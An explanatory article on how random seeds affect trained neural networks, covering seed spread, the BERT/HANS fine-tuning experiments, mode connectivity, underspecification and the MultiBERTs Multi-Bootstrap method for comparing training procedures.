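# Variation between random seeds as the baseline for explaining what neural networks learn

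## What a random seed changes and why one run is not enough

Training a neural network uses random numbers to set the network's starting state and to shuffle the examples it learns from. A single integer, the *random seed*, determines the sequence of these numbers, so changing the seed produces a different trained network. Two networks trained with different seeds can score alike on the usual test and still treat unfamiliar inputs differently, or reach the same answers through different internal computations.

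Researchers often try to explain why a network has some property by changing one thing about the training, such as removing one kind of text from the data, and then training again. If the property weakens, the removal may be the cause, but a new seed alone might have weakened it too. To attribute the weakening to the removal, researchers have to show that it exceeds the baseline variation between seeds.

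### How training produces a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The smallest networks that researchers study have thousands of weights, and a large language model has billions. Training starts with random weights. The computer takes a small group of training examples, called a *batch*, and calculates the network's outputs for them. It sums up the error of those outputs in one number, the *loss*, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Then it takes the next batch. One pass through all the examples is an *epoch*, and training can last for less than one epoch or for hundreds. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an early difference affects every later step.

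Language models are usually trained in at least two stages. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict words in ordinary text. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter stage that starts from the pretrained weights and trains the model on a particular task or behaviour. Both stages use random numbers, so a fine-tuned model depends on the random seed used in each.

Researchers then test the network on examples it did not see in training. In an *in-distribution* test, they draw these examples the same way as the training data. For a network trained on photographs of objects, they might use more photographs from the same collection. In an *out-of-distribution* test, they draw the examples differently, for example by using pencil sketches of the same objects.

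### What the seed sets and what it leaves open

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the usual sources of randomness in training a network. Random numbers set the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They also determine how *data augmentation* alters examples (by flipping or cropping an image, say) and which parts of the network *dropout* switches off at each step.

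Which sources of randomness the seed controls depends on the code. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which tests models that handle images and text, the seed changed only the initial weights, and the batches came in the same order in every run. The paper gives the one line of code that would reseed everything and predicts that this would modestly widen the spread. Two papers that report variation "across seeds" may therefore have varied different things.

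Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same network either. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits. It rounds 1000 + 0.4 to 1000, and adding another 0.4 leaves the total at 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1001. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) examines this problem in trained language models. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, split long sums among many parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time. The software also contributes. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) points to automatic selection between algorithms and to atomic operations, in which threads update a shared total one at a time, in whatever order they arrive.

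*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) separates the effect of this numerical noise from that of the seed. With all randomness removed from the training algorithm, repeat runs on a CPU agreed on every prediction, but hardware noise still changed some predictions on other hardware. The paper goes too far in calling that noise unavoidable, since Summers and Dinneen could switch off the random behaviour of cuDNN, a widely used GPU library, although this reduced speed by about 15%. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), Coakley and Gundersen did 18,600 training runs on GPUs with deterministic settings, after checking on short runs that the same seed gave the same results on different machines.

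Few large pretraining runs get that treatment, and in the rest the seed determines very little. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pretraining of a one-billion-weight language model twice with the same seed. Behaviour correlated at 0.844 between models from these same-seed runs, 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds, and 0.985 between models that shared a single pretraining run. Reusing the seed therefore reproduced little of the similarity that comes from sharing a run.

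### One source of randomness at a time

Many researchers used to assume that the initial weights caused most of the variation. Summers and Dinneen tested this by giving each source its own seed, holding all but one of them constant, and training 100 networks for each setting. The networks were 14-layer image classifiers, trained for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They reached about 90% accuracy on 10,000 test images. For each setting, Summers and Dinneen calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the 100 runs and the share of test images on which two runs gave different answers:

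| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order only | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation only | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN noise only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the four sources contributed independently, their variances would add, giving a combined standard deviation of about 0.47 points. The measured value is 0.26 points, hardly more than any one source produces alone.

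The last row of the table explains why. For that row, Summers and Dinneen kept every random choice the same and changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest step the number format allows, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In the pair of runs they describe in detail, the two networks differed by 10 points of accuracy after three epochs, though both finished near 90%. Across 100 such runs, the variation was almost as large as when all the sources of randomness varied together. Training magnifies any difference, so its source hardly matters. The same held for a small language model. Linear models, which have no hidden layers, still gave identical predictions on the whole test set after a one-bit change, but adding one hidden layer was enough to bring the instability back.

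Later work confirms the finding for longer training runs but not for short ones. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, repeated the experiment with 4,000 runs per setting. After 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when everything varied. After four epochs, the figures were 0.38 and 0.45, so the separate sources of variation still add up in short runs. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested when a small disturbance matters. They copied a network during training, nudged the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on identical batches. At the start of training, nudging a single weight led the copies to different solutions. Equally small nudges had a markedly smaller effect just 0.5% of the way through.

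That seems to contradict Summers and Dinneen, who introduced randomness only after 50 of their 500 epochs and found the final variation nearly as large as with randomness from the start. But Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once, while Summers and Dinneen left the source of randomness running until the end, in effect disturbing the network at every step. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread of accuracy, whereas Kwok and colleagues measured the rise in loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights.

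Fine-tuning starts from weights that are far from random, and Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. But more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning.

### Why one run per condition cannot settle a comparison

A *training procedure* is everything researchers fix before they draw the seed: the architecture, data, objective and settings. A *run* is one complete training of a network from one seed. *Seed spread* is how much a measured property differs between runs of one procedure, usually given as the standard deviation across seeds. A *retraining contrast* compares networks trained with and without one change to the procedure to explain why networks have a property.

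*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) defines the target of such a comparison mathematically. Let L(s) be the score that the network from seed s would get on an unlimited supply of test questions. The procedure's expected score is the average over seeds, θ = E[L(S)], and the mean score of several runs estimates it. If θ′ is the expected score of the changed procedure, a retraining contrast is meant to estimate θ′ − θ. One run per condition gives only L(s′) − L(s), the difference between two individual networks.

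In an invented example, a team suspects that a certain kind of training text makes models repeat spelling mistakes from the questions they are asked. It trains one model with the text and one without. The first repeats 0.35 of the mistakes and the second 0.25. The seed spread, meaning the standard deviation of scores across seeds, is 0.1, though the team does not know this. Five runs without the text might score 0.15, 0.22, 0.25, 0.31 and 0.42, so a score of 0.35 would be unremarkable even without the text. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1, or about 0.14. If the text had no effect and scores followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.1 or more would still appear about 48% of the time. The text may well have caused the gap, but the team cannot tell from this experiment. With only one run of each procedure, it also cannot estimate the seed spread, so it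 cannot see from its data that there is a problem.

Using the same seed for both models does not fix the comparison. Removing text changes the batches, and if changing one bit in one weight can lead training to a different result, changing the batches can too.

The tempting remedy is a longer test, because test questions are cheap and runs are expensive. Jordan's analysis shows what it buys. With n test questions, the variance of measured scores between runs is, on average over possible test sets,

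(1 − 1/n) × (variance of the true scores) + (1/n) × (average variance on a single question).

Adding questions shrinks the right-hand term towards zero but doesn't change the variance of the true scores. In the invented example, the standard deviation between runs is at most 0.101 with 1,000 questions and 0.100 with a million. All the answers from one network share its seed, so they are repeated measurements of a single draw, and measuring the variation between seeds requires more runs with different seeds.

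In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-weight language model to reason in Greek. They had spent weeks interpreting small differences between versions of the training data before they trained one configuration with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The usual error bar for a test of 1,000 questions, ±3.4 points, covers variation from the choice of questions but not variation between runs. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread between seeds (the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points), but the 7.7-point range was enough to show that differences between single runs could not support five conclusions they had already written down.

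A larger test set does help when most of the measured variation between seeds comes from which examples are in the test set. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier for 64 epochs each and found that their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. He estimated that it would be 0.03 points on an unlimited number of images from the same distribution. The runs that did best on one half of the test images were barely better than average on the other half. So when fully trained image classifiers are tested on in-distribution images, a seed that scores above average does so mostly because of the particular images in the test set.

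### Score, behaviour on new inputs, and learned algorithm

Jordan's near-identical classifiers differ more on other data. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated their true seed spread on several tests. It was 0.034 points of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and between 0.18 and 0.26 on three out-of-distribution sets, with the largest spread on sketches. These differences between the networks are still small, but they are real, and the usual test barely revealed them. The spread on other data can be much larger, as it was among a hundred fine-tunes of the language model BERT on a test of syntax.

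Runs can therefore differ in their score on the usual test, in their behaviour on new kinds of input, and in their *learned algorithm*, the sequence of internal computations a trained network uses to get from input to output. Two networks with perfect scores can have learned different algorithms, just as long division and repeated subtraction give the same quotient by different steps. The scores alone would not reveal which algorithm each network had learned.

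Comparing raw weights will not reveal such a difference, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Kwok and colleagues therefore searched for the reordering that best matched two diverged networks. The best match they found did not remove the barrier between the networks, and the networks' internal responses to the same images also differed. This suggests a real difference in function, though the search may have missed a better match. Showing that the networks use different algorithms would require analyzing their internals to work out what each one computes.

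Stability in one property across seeds does not imply stability in others. In the Greek experiment, accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, but the model reasoned in Greek under all three, and the typical length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The spread between seeds depends on the property and how it is measured, so researchers have to measure it separately for each property they want to explain.

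### Claims about a model and claims about a procedure

Studying a single model is still useful. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the *artifact*, one trained model, from the *procedure* that created it. "This model answers half of these questions wrongly" is a claim about an artifact. Testing it requires enough questions but no other seeds, and it may be the only claim that matters to a company deciding whether to release that model. Working out the algorithm inside one network is also the study of an artifact and requires no other seeds.

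"Training on this data makes models answer wrongly" is a claim about a training procedure, and a single trained model is only one sample of what that procedure produces. One run is enough to show that the procedure can produce wrong answers, but estimating how often it does so, or how strong the effect is on average, requires more runs.

Some effects of the seed, such as whether training fails, are best reported as a frequency. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four pretraining runs that differ only in their seed. Two diverged, meaning that their loss climbed and stayed high, and the other two remained stable. Any one of the four would have given a misleading picture of the procedure. The study therefore trains with 20 seeds per setting and reports the percentage that diverge. Without the noise deliberately added to the data, none of the 20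 runs diverged at any model size, which is good evidence that the noise was responsible. Even so, zero failures in 20 runs is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. According to Coakley and Gundersen, most studies of how model performance varies use between three and ten runs.

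## One hundred BERT fine-tunes tested on syntax

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. To adapt it to a task, researchers add a *classifier*, a small layer that turns BERT's output into one of a few labels, and fine-tune the whole network on labelled examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen did this 100 times from the same pretrained BERT, changing only the seed. The models scored almost identically on the usual test, but their accuracy on one simple kind of sentence ranged from 0% to 66%.

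### Three shortcuts and a test that exposes them

The task was *natural language inference*, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair. The correct label is *entailment* if the premise implies the hypothesis, *contradiction* if it implies that the hypothesis is false, and *neutral* otherwise. The training examples came from MNLI, a dataset of 392,702 labelled pairs from several genres of English.

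A model can score well on such data without working out who did what to whom. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described three shortcuts that predict entailment from the form of the sentences alone, and counted the MNLI training pairs that support and contradict each one:

| Shortcut | What it treats as implied by the premise | A pair on which it fails | MNLI pairs for / against |
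|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence built from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken string of those words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

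Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. Only 261 training pairs contradict the broadest shortcut, lexical overlap. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model could get those right with a separate shortcut about negation. Not relying on lexical overlap therefore lowers the training loss very little.

To find out whether models use these shortcuts, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), an out-of-distribution test of 30,000 pairs. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. For each shortcut, five templates produce pairs where its answer, entailment, is right, and five produce pairs where it is wrong. HANS merges contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. A model that relies on a shortcut scores near 100% on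 that shortcut's entailment pairs and near 0% on its non-entailment pairs. People find HANS harder than MNLI, but crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, getting 75% of the entailment pairs and 77% of the non-entailment pairs right.

### Where the runs agreed and where they differed

McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned each copy for three epochs. The seed determined the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Everything else, including the pretrained weights, stayed the same. On 9,815 MNLI pairs held back from training, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 runs were right on the same 6,526 pairs and wrong on the same 526.

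HANS separated them, though only on some constructions. On its entailment pairs, average accuracy for each shortcut stayed between 93% and 100% in every run. The differences appeared on the non-entailment pairs, of which these are a selection (accuracy in %, standard deviation in points):

| Construction | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
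| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Clause under "unless" or "if" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Clause joined by "or" | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. → The athletes saw the author. | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

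All 100 runs make the same mistake on passives, so their accuracy is near zero and has little room to vary. The small spread is therefore not evidence of reliability. On swapped subjects and objects, the runs range from rejecting none of the false hypotheses to rejecting many. Accuracy on the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap, averaged over its five templates, ran from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard deviation was 2 points for subsequence and 4 for constituent.

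The swings are so large partly because of how HANS is built. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) split the variance of a test score into the variance of the answers to single examples and the covariance between answers to different examples. They found that covariance accounts for most of the variance on the unstable tests, because similar examples tend to flip between right and wrong together. If a run had a 19% chance of getting each of the swap template's 1,000 pairs right, independently of the others, accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The actual standard deviation is 17 points, about what five independent questions would give.

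On MNLI, by contrast, two runs disagree on about 680 of the 9,815 pairs, but those pairs have little in common. A run's gains on some pairs mostly cancel its losses on others, so the score stays stable. HANS has a thousand examples of each of a few constructions, so differences between runs are less likely to cancel.

Zhou and colleagues also trained several architectures with ten seeds each. After they adjusted for the size of the tests, the spread across seeds on HANS was 11 times the spread on MNLI for the smaller BERT model, 18 times for the larger one and 15 times for RoBERTa, a BERT variant with more pretraining. They describe the instability as independent of the model, but the ratio was only 0.8 for ESIM, an older architecture. ESIM had labelled almost every HANS pair as entailment in the original study, which would leave its score little room to vary.

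### Separate regions of the loss surface

Training is like walking downhill across a landscape in which each point is a setting of all the weights and the height is the loss. The walk ends at a low point, called a *minimum*. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the MNLI landscape has many minima that BERT is equally likely to reach. A network's *inductive bias* is its tendency towards some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They argue that BERT's bias is too weak to favour one minimum, so the initial weights and the order of the examples determine which one a run reaches. If so, an architecture with a stronger bias should reduce the variation, as should training data that contains more of the constructions on which the shortcuts fail.

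They did not examine the landscape itself. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, did so for the same 100 models. Given two trained networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, they built a series of blended networks along the straight line between them:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α running from 0 to 1.

Two networks with equal loss have *linear mode connectivity* if no blend on this line has a higher loss than they do. Otherwise a *barrier* separates them, whose height is the largest value along the line of

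L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)],

where L is the loss. To compare all pairs of models, Juneja and colleagues used the highest barrier on any segment of the line. They calculated it from blends at intervals of one tenth, using 512 MNLI examples that were not in the training data.

Juneja and colleagues found that the five BERT models that did best on the lexical-overlap pairs were well connected to one another, and so were the five worst, but the lines between the two groups crossed a barrier. Fine-tunes of a single pretrained model had looked like good candidates for connectivity, because earlier work on image classifiers had found such fine-tunes connected. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that researchers commonly observe connectivity when networks share the early part of their training, or when someone has reordered the neurons of one to match the other. A search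 found no reordering of the BERT models' neurons that would help connect the two groups.

Juneja and colleagues grouped all 100 models by the barriers between them and got a cluster of 88 and a cluster of 12. The large cluster averaged 30.1% accuracy on the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap, and the small one 9.6%. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the paper's label "generalizing" for the better models is relative. Models in the small cluster, however, tended to do better on the non-entailment pairs for the constituent shortcut. The researchers infer that models in the large cluster are sensitive to grammatical units and sometimes rely on them too much, while those in the small cluster treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

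This supports part of the explanation that McCoy, Min and Linzen offered. Changing the seed can send BERT to different regions of the loss landscape that correspond to different ways of handling new sentences. In a similar experiment on pairs of questions, further training sometimes moved models near the boundary between two clusters into the larger one, while models deep inside either cluster moved further in.

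The small cluster did slightly worse on MNLI, however, averaging 83.9% against the large cluster's 84.4%, and even the best of its 12 models fell one standard deviation below the large cluster's mean. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between the two kinds of model along which the MNLI loss stayed almost constant while performance on the lexical-overlap pairs got worse. A barrier on the straight line between two models therefore does not mean that each is surrounded by high loss.

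The division into two clusters accounts for only about 29% of the variance between runs, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Within the large cluster, accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs still had a standard deviation of 11 points, compared with 12 across all 100 runs. A model's position relative to the two clusters predicts more than membership alone, because models near the boundary behave in intermediate ways. The result is closer to a continuum than to the clean split that some small networks show when they learn one of two grammar rules.

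The clusters may also be specific to this pretrained model. RoBERTa showed no clear clusters, although its barriers were about as high and it did better on HANS. Training BERT's classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the barriers but changed the distribution of HANS scores only slightly, so the barriers are probably not the main cause of the spread in those scores.

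More recent work also suggests that linear connectivity often accompanies shared generalization but doesn't guarantee that two models give the same answers. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), the straight line between two fine-tunes with different seeds had a barrier of only 0.7 points of accuracy, yet the two models disagreed on 8.3% of decisions. The blend halfway between them disagreed with each on fewer than 5%, so behaviour changed gradually along the line. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) compares small add-on modules trained in English with modules trained in other languages. The modules were connected for inference and question answering, where skills learned in English carried over, but not for mathematics.

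### Splicing the models together

The barriers do not show which part of the network differs. To find out, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used *model stitching* in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*. They fed the output of one fine-tune's early layers directly into the later layers of another and measured the combined network's accuracy on MNLI. If the two models represent sentences the same way where they join, the combined network should be as accurate as the originals.

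They used the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on lexical overlap, which gives 190 pairs. Joining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy, whichever layer they were joined at. Joining a good model to a bad one also barely reduced accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy dropped markedly once the first model supplied more than three quarters of the layers, or about nine of the 12 in this version of BERT. A statistical comparison of the models' internal responses to MNLI sentences also found the difference in the late layers.

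Brown and colleagues conclude that all the models build generally useful features in their early layers, and that only in the late layers do some come to rely on the shortcut and others on syntax. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, which makes the similarity of the early layers less surprising. The experiment also left out the 80 models in the middle of the range. It gives a good idea of where the extreme models differ, but doesn't show what their late layers compute.

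### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the general problem a name. Let the *risk* of a trained model f be its expected loss on data drawn like the training data:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is an input, Y its correct label and ℓ the loss on one example. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different models with similarly low risk. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data, because in-distribution testing gives no grounds for choosing between them.

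D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. If doctors tend to draw ink marks around suspicious moles, for example, a model that uses the ink will score better on their photographs and fail on photographs without it. Every run should then show the same defect. The universal failure on HANS passives looks more like such a conflict, since changing the seed does not fix it. The results on swapped subjects and objects fit underspecification, because the runs that fail and those that partly succeed have nearly the same MNLI accuracy.

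To detect underspecification, they retrain a model with different seeds, confirm that the copies score alike in-distribution, and then give them *stress tests*, which probe a particular behaviour that the ordinary test misses. They check whether the copies vary more on the stress tests than on the ordinary one, whether ordinary scores predict stress-test scores, and whether the differences are systematic. Changing the seed yields only some of the models a training procedure could produce, so little variation does not rule out underspecification.

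In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On images with altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A larger classifier with much more pretraining data varied less on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but more on images with altered contrast, where its standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

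For language, they pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy on MNLI with 20 seeds. McCoy, Min and Linzen, who had kept the pretrained weights fixed, had guessed that repeating the pretraining would add variation, and it did. Average HANS accuracy differed between the five pretrainings by more than fine-tuning seeds alone would explain, while accuracy on the main MNLI test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. The published ratio of variances implies that the pretraining seed accounted for roughly 16% of the variance in HANS accuracy and the fine-tuning seed for the rest. Five pretrainings are too few for a precise estimate, but the 25 in the MultiBERTs collection allow a better one.

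MNLI accuracy barely predicted which runs did well on HANS (rank correlation 0.07, 95% interval −0.14 to 0.27). This seems at odds with the smaller BERT, whose 12 worst-placed models also did slightly worse on MNLI. But D'Amour and colleagues used a single HANS score for all constructions. Juneja and colleagues found that models that do better on non-entailment pairs tend to do worse on entailment pairs, so a combined score can hide part of the pattern.

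The same method revealed variation in social bias. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the five pretrained models to rate how similar two sentences are, then compared how closely each model matched a sentence about a person with a given job to one about a man and one about a woman. The correlation between the models' gender associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across runs. They therefore advise using several seeds before drawing conclusions about an architecture.

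### Comparing architectures with one run each

The original HANS study shows what can go wrong without those extra seeds. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen reported one result for each of four architectures. One was BERT and another was SPINN, which processes a sentence according to its grammatical tree. The later 100 runs show how much BERT's result depended on the seed (accuracy on non-entailment pairs in %, standard deviation in points):

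| Shortcut | SPINN, one result | BERT, one result | BERT, range of 100 runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2 | 16 | 5–55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence | 6 | 4 | 1–14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent | 11 | 16 | 3–24 | 13 | 4 |

SPINN had the best score on subsequence pairs, and the study suggested that its tree-shaped input might be the reason. Its lead over BERT was two points, the same as BERT's standard deviation between seeds. If BERT's scores follow a bell curve, about three runs in ten would have beaten SPINN. BERT did better than SPINN on constituent pairs, but by the same calculation about three runs in ten would have scored below SPINN. Both calculations treat SPINN's score as fixed, although it presumably varies too. BERT's lead on lexical overlap is more secure, since even the worst of the 100 BERT runs beat SPINN's single result. The original BERT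 run scored below BERT's average.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen based one argument on BERT's 0% accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. Other research had indicated that pretrained BERT can tell subjects from objects, so they reasoned that MNLI does not make clear how this information bears on inference. Their broader point, that MNLI is a poor guide to syntax, still stands. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% with the same architecture and data, so how BERT treated these sentences depended partly on the seed.

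Suppose two architectures both have BERT's mean and spread on the lexical-overlap pairs, so that the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 17 points. If that difference is normally distributed, a gap of 20 points or more would appear in about 24% of comparisons, and a researcher might well conclude that the higher-scoring architecture handles syntax better. If one architecture were 10 points better on average, it would still score lower about 28% of the time. The researcher could not detect the mistake from the MNLI scores, because they would probably be within a point of each other.

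Some effects are large enough to detect with one run. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen also retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs made from the HANS templates. Its accuracy on the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap rose from 16% to 100%. None of the 100 runs without the extra pairs exceeded 55%, so a lucky seed is very unlikely to explain the improvement.

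## Twenty-five BERT pretrainings and a test of a debiasing method

The hundred BERT fine-tunes all started from the same pretrained weights, which Google released. Much other research on BERT uses these weights too, so a finding about "BERT" may hold only for that pretraining run. To find out which results hold across new runs, Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds and released the models as the MultiBERTs. They also developed a statistical method that uses such a collection of models to compare training procedures, and they used it to test whether a change to the training text reduces gender bias.

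### The MultiBERTs collection

BERT learns by predicting *masked* (hidden) words in ordinary text. In the MultiBERTs, the seed determined the initial weights and the order of the text. Each run lasted two million steps and took about 4.5 days on 16 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips), or roughly 1,728 TPU-hours. The release also includes 28 *checkpoints* for each of five runs. These are copies of the weights saved during training, every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and every 100,000 steps after that.

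The intermediate checkpoints let other researchers check whether learning follows the same course across seeds. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023), which traces how linguistic information emerges during training, used them for this purpose. Performance on many of its tasks had already levelled off by the first checkpoint, so the study had to train its own models to cover the first 20,000 steps.

Fine-tuned models disagree more when their pretraining seeds also differ. Two models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different answers on 6.4% of MNLI pairs, compared with 9.9% when the pretraining seed differed too. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, disagreement rose from 11.7% to 18.1%. The proportional increase was about 55% in both cases, although Sellam and colleagues stress that the gap is wider on HANS. Accuracy on those HANS pairs varied by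 nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

Google's original BERT differs from the 25 new models in more than its random seed. Its exact training text is unavailable, so Sellam and colleagues used a later version of the same sources, English Wikipedia and a collection of books. They also trained for twice as many steps. On most tasks the original scores within the range of the new models, but it beats all of them at recognizing duplicate questions and does worse than they do on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. Either the seed or the changes to the procedure could explain these differences.

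### How the Multi-Bootstrap works

The target is again θ, the procedure's expected score over seeds. Its estimate, θ̂, is the mean measured score of the n_s available seeds. This estimate would change with new seeds, and it would also change with new test examples. The *Multi-Bootstrap* measures both kinds of uncertainty together. It extends the *bootstrap*, a standard technique that treats the available sample as a stand-in for the whole population and draws new samples from it. Given a table with one row per test example and one column per seed, the steps are:

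1. Draw n_s seeds at random from the n_s available, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw n_x test examples from the n_x available in the same way.
3. Score every drawn seed on the drawn examples and average the scores. Call the result θ̂*.
4. Repeat many times. Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions.

The spread of θ̂* around θ̂ then estimates how far θ̂ itself is likely to be from θ.

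Researchers often fine-tune each pretrained model several times. These fine-tuning runs are nested within the pretraining seed, because they share everything peculiar to that pretrained model. The Multi-Bootstrap averages over them and resamples only the pretraining seeds. Treating 25 pretrainings with five fine-tuning runs each as 125 independent runs would exaggerate the evidence.

Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works for large samples. According to their Theorem 1, if the numbers of seeds and examples both grow without limit in a fixed ratio, the error θ̂ − θ approaches a normal distribution centred on zero, and the resampled error θ̂* − θ̂ approaches the same distribution. (To keep the errors from shrinking to nothing, the theorem multiplies both by √n, where n = n_s + n_x.) It follows from the proof that, in large samples, the variance of θ̂ is approximately

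(variance of true scores between seeds)/n_s + (variance between examples of the score averaged over seeds)/n_x.

More test examples reduce only the second term, and more seeds reduce only the first.

The theorem assumes that the seeds and the examples are independent draws, that the scores have finite variance, and that the measure is an average over examples, as accuracy is. Sellam and colleagues conjecture that the method extends to other measures that behave like averages in large samples. Their measure of gender bias is a correlation, so the bias results below depend on that conjecture. The conjecture is plausible because a correlation is a smooth function of several averages.

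The theorem doesn't establish how many seeds are enough, and Sellam and colleagues could not prove how quickly the approximation improves. The method fails with one seed, because every resample contains that seed and the estimated variation between seeds is zero. More generally, resampling n_s seeds multiplies their contribution to the standard error by √((n_s − 1)/n_s), which understates it by 2% with 25 seeds and 11% with five.

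*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) handles this limit sensibly. It trains small image detectors with four seeds per setting and reports bootstrap intervals only as a description of those four runs, because four observations are too few to describe the procedure reliably. Even if the results for all four seeds changed in the same direction, a two-sided test based on direction alone would give p = 0.125.

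### Fixed, paired and unpaired comparisons

How researchers resample depends on what they are comparing a procedure with. In a *fixed-baseline* design, they compare it with a single number, such as human accuracy or the score of one published model. They resample the procedure's seeds and compare the results with that number. On SQuAD 2.0, for example, the MultiBERTs beat the original BERT by an average of between 1.9 and 2.9 points (95% interval). The new procedure therefore does better on average than that one model, but researchers can't tell from this how Google's original procedure would do on average, because they have only one run of it.

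In a *paired* design, each changed model starts from the same trained checkpoint as an unchanged one. The Multi-Bootstrap draws the same seeds and the same examples for both sides and calculates the difference

δ̂* = θ̂*_changed − θ̂*_unchanged

in each resample. If a checkpoint scores unusually high both before and after the change, its peculiarity cancels out of the difference. Pairing can therefore detect an effect with fewer runs, provided the two scores are positively correlated.

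In an *unpaired* design, the two sides come from separate training runs, perhaps because the change affects pretraining from the first step. The method draws seeds independently for each side but uses the same test examples for both. It assumes that the seed errors on the two sides are uncorrelated. If they are positively correlated, the result is conservative.

Merely using the same seed number on both sides does not create a pair in this sense.

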